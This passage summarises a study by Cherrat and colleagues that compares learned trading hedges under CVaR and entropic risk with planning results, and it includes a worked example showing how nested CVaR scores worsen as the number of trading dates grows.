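Cherrat and colleagues use direct policy search to optimise a trader's hedge under CVaR and under the ERM, and compare the results with those of a planning method for each criterion. The learned hedges come within 2% of the planning results, and different criteria lead to different hedges. The researchers also consider several other weightings of the quantiles, but no variance penalty.

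The hedges differ most clearly in how they respond to past losses. The entropic trader ignores them, while the CVaR trader responds to the gap between the current result and a threshold. When the result is far below the threshold, the CVaR trader acts as if risk didn't matter. When it is far above, the trader considers only the price paths that could bring it back below the threshold. Neither criterion makes a trader more careful after a large loss.

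The study keeps the ERM finite by using a limited set of simulated prices, so the entropic hedge may depend on the most extreme price in that set.

Cherrat and colleagues also find that nested CVaR performs worse than CVaR applied once to the whole result. They give a simple reason why its score is hard to interpret. Suppose the total hedging error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and consists of N equal, independent parts, one for each trading date. The CVaR of the total at 5% is −2.06σ for any N. Each part has a standard deviation of σ/√N, so adding up their separate CVaRs gives

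$$N \times \left(-2.06\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}\right) = -2.06\,\sigma\sqrt{N}$$

With 63 daily adjustments, the nested score is about −16.4σ. Splitting the same total risk across more trading dates worsens the score, even though the distribution of the final profit or loss stays the same.
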